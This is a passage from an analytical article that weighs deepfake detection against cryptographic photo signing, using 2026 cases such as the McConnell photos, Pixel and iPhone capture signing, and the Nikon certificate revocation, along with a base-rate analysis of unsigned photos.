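That set a deadline of July 2020. The prediction is hard to score because he didn't say who would be unable to detect the fakes, or whether one superb fake would count. The early evidence that Truepic cites came later and concerned still headshots, which are much easier to fake than a moving, talking person. In its 2024 post, Truepic pointed to work by Berkeley researchers, from about two years before, in which people had a 50/50 chance of telling AI-generated headshots from real ones.

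The commercial vendor Ceartas gives pooled results in which people correctly identified 57% of video deepfakes. Across all media, they recognized 56% of fakes and 68% of real items, so they leaned toward believing what they saw. That is close to guessing, and McGregor was right about the direction. But he was probably too early, and "undetectable" was too strong for people who look carefully. Deepfake-Eval-2024 labeled its 2024 fakes partly by checking for lips out of sync with the voice and impossible anatomy. Its reviewers disagreed with each other on fewer than 10% of items, so Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts are at least 90% accurate. Agreement is weaker evidence than a test against known answers, since two reviewers can make the same mistake.

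### Two pictures of Mitch McConnell

Summerville's article also contains the most durable reply to McGregor. She explained that signing at capture works only on pictures taken with the technology, while forensic methods can be applied to any photo, including one that is decades old. Matt Turek, who ran DARPA's media forensics program, said that both were necessary and that he doubted there was "one silver bullet algorithm". Turek was funding forensic research, so he also had a stake in the debate. But his point doesn't depend on how good detectors are, because nobody can go back and sign an old photo at the moment of capture.

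A case from July 2026 shows what forensics can do for such a picture. Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky had been out of public view for weeks after going into hospital when his office released a photo on July 12 of him with his wife, holding a newspaper. Social media users, including the activist Laura Loomer, said it looked AI-generated or dated from a hospital stay in 2023. X's chatbot Grok repeated the 2023 story. For the PolitiFact fact-check *No, Mitch McConnell photo is not AI or from 2023*, McCullough (2026) asked two forensics experts to examine the photo. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University analyzed the pixels, Farid's team looked at the faces, lighting and shading, and neither found signs of AI.

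Finding "no signs of AI" in a photo is weaker than finding that it is real, especially since Farid had spoken a week earlier of fakes that evade his tools. The date was even harder to establish. Stamm said there was no ironclad way to tell when someone took a photo once it had traveled online. The newspaper in the photo helped, because it matched the Washington Post's sports page for Sunday, July 12. So the photo could hardly be older than that, and it couldn't be newer than its release. A signature with a trusted timestamp would have settled the latest possible date but not the earliest, unless the camera's clock was trustworthy. Doubters had taken the newspaper's blurry print as proof of AI, but Stamm attributed the blur to ordinary distance and compression.

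Five days before the real photo came out, an X account posted a fake one of McConnell on life support. Payne (2026) ran it through OpenAI's public checker for the Lead Stories fact-check *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*. The checker found a SynthID watermark, Google's hidden signal in the pixels, which showed that the picture came from OpenAI's tools. Payne also noted tangled tubes, waxy skin and warped machines in the background. Seven years after McGregor's forecast, a widely shared fake still had flaws that a person could see, though they are easier to find once you know the picture is fake.

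A conventional detector depends on accidental traces, which fade as generators improve. A watermark is a faint pattern that the generator's maker adds on purpose as the image is created, and a matching checker looks for it. Greater realism doesn't weaken the pattern. In this respect a watermark is closer to provenance than to detection, and McGregor could reasonably say that the McConnell case supports his side, because somebody marked the file at its source. However, the mark went on the fake instead of on the real photo.

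The watermark was also still readable after users took screenshots of the picture and shared them on Reddit and X, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026). Signed records often don't survive this, which is why OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes using both, with the watermark as a simpler signal in case the record goes missing.

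On May 19, 2026, seven weeks before the fake appeared, OpenAI announced that it was adopting SynthID for images. If the hoaxer had made the same picture a few months earlier, or with an open-source model that adds no watermark, the checker would probably have had nothing to find. A miss is therefore almost no evidence that a picture is real, although a hit is strong evidence that AI made it. OpenAI's checker draws no firm conclusion when it finds no signal, and at launch it covered only OpenAI's own output. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* describes a similar limit in Gemini, which recognizes only content from Google's AI tools even though other companies have begun to use SynthID. Somebody with a suspicious picture has to try one company's checker after another. In July, OpenAI opened its checker to other companies' software, so a platform can at least run that check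 automatically.

Even a company's check for its own watermark can be inconclusive. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how journalists asked Gemini whether Google's AI had altered the picture and got no settled answer. They already had a better clue, because Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene less than an hour before the White House did, and in her version Levy Armstrong was composed. The fact-checking site Snopes uses Google's SynthID in nearly all its stories about fake images but doesn't recommend relying on it alone.

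## Does signing hold up? Cameras, attacks and platforms in use

In December 2018, McGregor expected signing to take about ten years to reach phones' built-in cameras and social media, Axios reported. It reached phones sooner. Google's Pixel 10 phones came out in 2025 with signing built in, and Apple followed in September 2026 with a different system for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Each company designed its own system, so neither is a Truepic product. Truepic's 2030 goal of a shared visual reality online, from a press release that Android Police printed, depends on signing reaching social media too.

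On the Pixel 10, every photo from Google's camera app carries a Content Credential. Google (2025) reports that the app earned Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating in the program C2PA set up to keep certificates away from fake apps. The phone signs each photo with a key that it uses only once, according to Security Affairs' *Google Pixel 10 adds C2PA to camera and Photos*. It can also add a trusted time-stamp without an internet connection, to show that it signed the photo before its certificate expired.

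### Apple's digital negative

Apple started from the fact that a camera sensor's raw readings are not yet a picture. Software must first fill in missing colors, correct for the lens and adjust the tones. This processing also makes detection harder. Pawel Korus, an engineering professor at New York University, said in Axios' *A digital breadcrumb trail for deepfakes* in 2019 that forensics was starting to break because cameras were doing "more and more interesting things".

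Malicious software can swap in false pixels before the phone signs the finished picture, but if the phone signs only the raw sensor readings, the signature covers something nobody can view. Apple's security paper on Apple Reference Image (2026) describes a way around both problems that splits the work in two.

When the photographer selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state where its own firmware can't alter the pixels. It signs the readings immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system receives them. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, explains that each sensor generates its private key on the factory line and never releases it. A separate security chip signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom setting. Apple calls the signed bundle a "secure digital negative".

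The negative also contains limits on when the photo was taken. The phone fetches a signed time token from Apple about every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs that token together with the pixels, which shows that the photo isn't older than the token. The newspaper in Mitch McConnell's photo served the same purpose, which an ordinary time-stamp can't. After the shot, the phone fetches a second token, which sets the latest possible time. These limits are further apart when the phone is offline. If it has been offline for two days, its last token is two days old, and TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) says the second has to wait until the phone reconnects.

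The photographer can then choose to "develop" the negative. The phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff can't see the data. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and the security chip belong to the same phone, and do the minimum processing needed to produce a JPEG. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple's assurance that outside experts can examine the software that does this. Apple then signs the JPEG. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so viewers can tell from it that Apple vouches for the photo, but not who took it.

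McGregor's 2018 design similarly used the phone as a "lens" and did the main processing on a server. Apple's main improvement is giving the server a signature from the sensor itself to check.

Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor. To do this, it keeps a private record of which sensor produced each photo, but it doesn't keep the images. According to Apple's paper, an outside observer can't use the system to show that several images came from the same iPhone. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Apple's Verified Photography System* that the system can show this, and a reader pointed out the conflict under his post. Another reader worried that somebody could declare a journalist's phone compromised to discredit the photos on it. Nothing suggests that Apple has done this, but the design gives one company the power to do it.

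Apple argues that systems based on C2PA sign too late and can tie a photo to a public identity. The first criticism has merit, because signing at the sensor closes a gap that signing in an app leaves open. The second is weaker, because the Pixel follows the C2PA standard and Google says nobody can link Pixel photos to each other or to the person who took them. Apple sells phones on their security, so it has a reason to emphasize the difference. Its choice is also inconvenient for McGregor, who wants everybody on one open standard.

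Few photos will have Apple's protection for now. Reference Image is opt-in and works only with the main camera on two models, the cheaper of which starts at $1,199. In its launch announcement, Apple (2026) said the feature would not be available in China at first, and that users in the EU could develop and view reference images but not take them. Google's protection is probably weaker, but it covers every Pixel Camera photo, which may matter more to people trying to judge the photos they see online.

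### Signed photos that mislead

A rebroadcast attack, such as photographing a laptop screen, could pass all the signature checks in Apple's design, because a real sensor captured real light at the stated time. Apple also runs an AI model that scores whether the raw data have the physical characteristics of Apple's sensors. Gregory notes that the security paper does not specify whether this analysis looks for photographed screens, although specialist capture apps have checked for them for some time.

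A signed photo can also carry a false location, as in McGregor's example of the jewelry in the department store. Apple's system avoids this problem by not relying on location. That suits a photographer in a war zone who has good reason to hide their location, but it doesn't help an insurer who needs to know that the jewelry was in the customer's home.

McGregor's answer to these attacks, and to the false data that a compromised phone can feed to the signing software, is to test for flat scenes and screen ripples and to use device attestation. Attestation resembles signing because it relies on cryptographic evidence about the state of the device. The flatness and ripple tests are detection, and Truepic's older practice of comparing GPS with nearby Wi-Fi signals was too. Apple's scoring model is also detection, and Apple keeps its workings private so that forgers can't practice against it.

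In practice, McGregor's alternative to detection includes a good deal of detection at the moment of capture. This is better than examining a file of unknown origin, but McGregor has published no error rates for these tests, so nobody can say how often a signed photo of a screen passes them.

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera through a firmware update in August 2025. The following month, a photographer named Adam Horshack showed that the camera's multiple-exposure function could produce a signed photo from an image that had no credentials. He didn't have to break any cryptography, because the camera itself signed an image it shouldn't have signed. Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

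The revocation also affected honest photographers. Truepic's practice of issuing a new certificate for each photo and Apple's ability to revoke a single sensor look better by comparison. But narrow revocation works only when the company can tell which photos are false. If every camera of one model has the same firmware flaw, the company may have to revoke all of their certificates anyway.

### After the upload

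In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see the notice. The test used only one video, which had a label marking it as a fake instead of a signature on a real photo. But both kinds of record follow the same standard and travel inside the file, so a platform that discards one will probably discard the other.

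McGregor made much the same complaint about platforms in 2023. Since then, cameras have improved much faster than the systems that carry their images to viewers.

Microsoft examined the whole route in a February 2026 report. The company co-founded C2PA, and its venture fund led Truepic's 2021 funding round. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the report, mentions the company's role in founding C2PA but not the Truepic investment. The authors had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of provenance, so their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise.

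They concluded that a viewer can have high confidence in a C2PA record if a device or service created and signed it in a highly secure environment. A conventional offline camera doesn't qualify. It would need a secure enclave, a walled-off part of the hardware that protects the keys, roughly like what the Pixel and the new iPhones have. That finding gives viewers less reason to trust many cameras that could carry a C2PA logo. It also fits what happened to Nikon, although a secure enclave alone would not stop a camera from signing the wrong picture.

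Microsoft recommends linking an invisible watermark to the signed record, so that software can use the watermark to recover the record if it goes missing. This would help on platforms that strip a file's metadata but leave the pixels mostly unchanged. The idea is plausible, since Google's SynthID watermark survived screenshots in the McConnell case. Microsoft was less enthusiastic about fingerprinting, which matches a picture against a database of known ones. It says fingerprinting can help an investigator but can't provide high confidence and may cost a lot at scale.

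*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. These attacks are the most troubling part of the report for McGregor's fourth claim. Suppose a government dislikes a signed photo of a bombed hospital. Somebody could make a trivial change to the sky with an AI editor that accurately records its use, then circulate the new version with its AI label. Viewers who glance at the label may dismiss the whole scene. The label would then help guilty parties dismiss real evidence, which McGregor wants signatures to prevent.

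Microsoft suggests letting viewers see which part of a picture somebody edited. That would expose the trick with the sky, at least to people who open the record.

### What an unsigned photo means

Even if signatures were perfect, most people would still spend much of their time looking at photos without one. How suspicious they should be depends on how many real photos are signed. Let *b* be the fraction of all photos that are fake and *s* the fraction of real photos that reach the viewer with a valid signature. If no fake carries a camera's signature, the chance that an unsigned photo is fake is

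*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)).

The table assumes that 1% of photos are fake. That figure is made up, as are the signing rates.

| Real photos that arrive signed | Chance that an unsigned photo is fake | Real unsigned photos for each fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 89 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 50 |
| 95% | 17% | 5 |
| 99% | 50% | 1 |

If only 10% of real photos arrive signed, a missing signature is almost worthless as a warning, because it raises the chance of a fake only from 1% to 1.1%. Even when 95% arrive signed, five out of six unsigned photos are real. If cameras sign 95% of real photos but platforms strip half of those signatures, only 47.5% arrive signed, and the chance that an unsigned photo is fake drops from about one in six to 1.9%.

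A signed photo from a bombed street is still much better evidence than an unsigned one, whether or not other cameras sign theirs. But for many years at least, people can't treat a missing signature as a sign of fakery. McGregor's promise that viewers could "stop guessing" depends on nearly universal signing and on platforms leaving the records intact.

The arithmetic also gives some weight to an objection that Sam Gregory of WITNESS made in the 2019 Axios article. He feared that if authentication became the norm, it "might work against people who are already marginalized". He predicted that the people excluded would be in the Global South or have jailbroken phones (ones whose owners have removed the maker's restrictions), and that they would probably be women and live in rural areas. Axios added people who can't safely reveal their location, which was a practical concern because Serelay,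 one of the start-ups in the article, saved about 100 sensor readings with every photo, including GPS.

If a million photos included 10,000 fakes and 95% of the real ones were signed, 49,500 real photos would have no signature. A viewer who rejected everything unsigned would reject all of them, and if Gregory is right, they would come disproportionately from people who already struggle to be believed. Wider adoption would shrink this group but make things worse for those still in it, because viewers would have more reason to doubt them.

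Seven years later, Gregory was much more positive about Apple's design. He praised it for separating trust in a photo from the photographer's identity, for not gathering location data, and for letting Apple respond when something goes wrong. He called its capture method the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality. His endorsement is meaningful because he had worried about surveillance, but he had also spent more than a decade asking for such a feature and had talked to Apple about it around 2016.

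Apple has addressed the privacy part of his 2019 objection better than the access part. A villager with a ten-year-old phone can't take a reference image, and neither can most people with a new one. The privacy protection is also incomplete. Apple warns, in instructions a reader quoted on Schneier's blog, that a photo shared before development may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, even if the photographer zoomed in. Development requires an upload to Apple's servers, so a photographer who takes a picture offline and hands over the file before reconnecting may identify their phone.

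The device attestation that McGregor recommends worsens the access problem. Fraud departments have good reasons to want it, but it is designed to exclude people with jailbroken phones.

### Companies that can insist on a signature

An insurer can refuse an unsigned photo without accusing the customer of lying, and a customer whose phone won't run the app can ask for an inspector. The photo also goes straight from the app to the claims department instead of through a platform, so its record stays intact.

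Ibrahim wants to extend this model to every important decision that AI makes or influences. In October 2026 he argued that AI systems should run on authenticated images, and gave examples from insurance claims to drone strikes. Ibrahim, whose employer sells signing, cited a study by Verisk, an insurance data supplier, in which 99% of insurers had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents and only 32% felt very confident about detecting deepfakes. These figures show that insurers are worried, but they don't measure how much fraud gets through or how much of it signing would prevent.

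His case is strongest for routine insurance claims. Suppose an AI system approves small car repairs without human review. If it accepts unsigned uploads, a fraudster can try hundreds of generated dents at almost no cost. If it requires signed captures and has decent tests for photos taken of a screen, the fraudster needs a phone, a real car and some real damage for each attempt. This makes fraud slower and more expensive, so the requirement is worthwhile even if it doesn't catch every fraud.

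Ibrahim goes too far when he writes that authentication built into capture verifies "critical metadata". McGregor's jewelry example shows why that verification depends on an uncompromised phone and on checks beyond the signature. The drone strike is a harder case because the enemy decides what to put in front of the camera. A military can require its own drones to sign their video, but that would only help against tampering with the feed. A drone filming an inflatable tank would produce an authentic image, and an AI system that took the valid signature as evidence of a real tank would order a strike on it.
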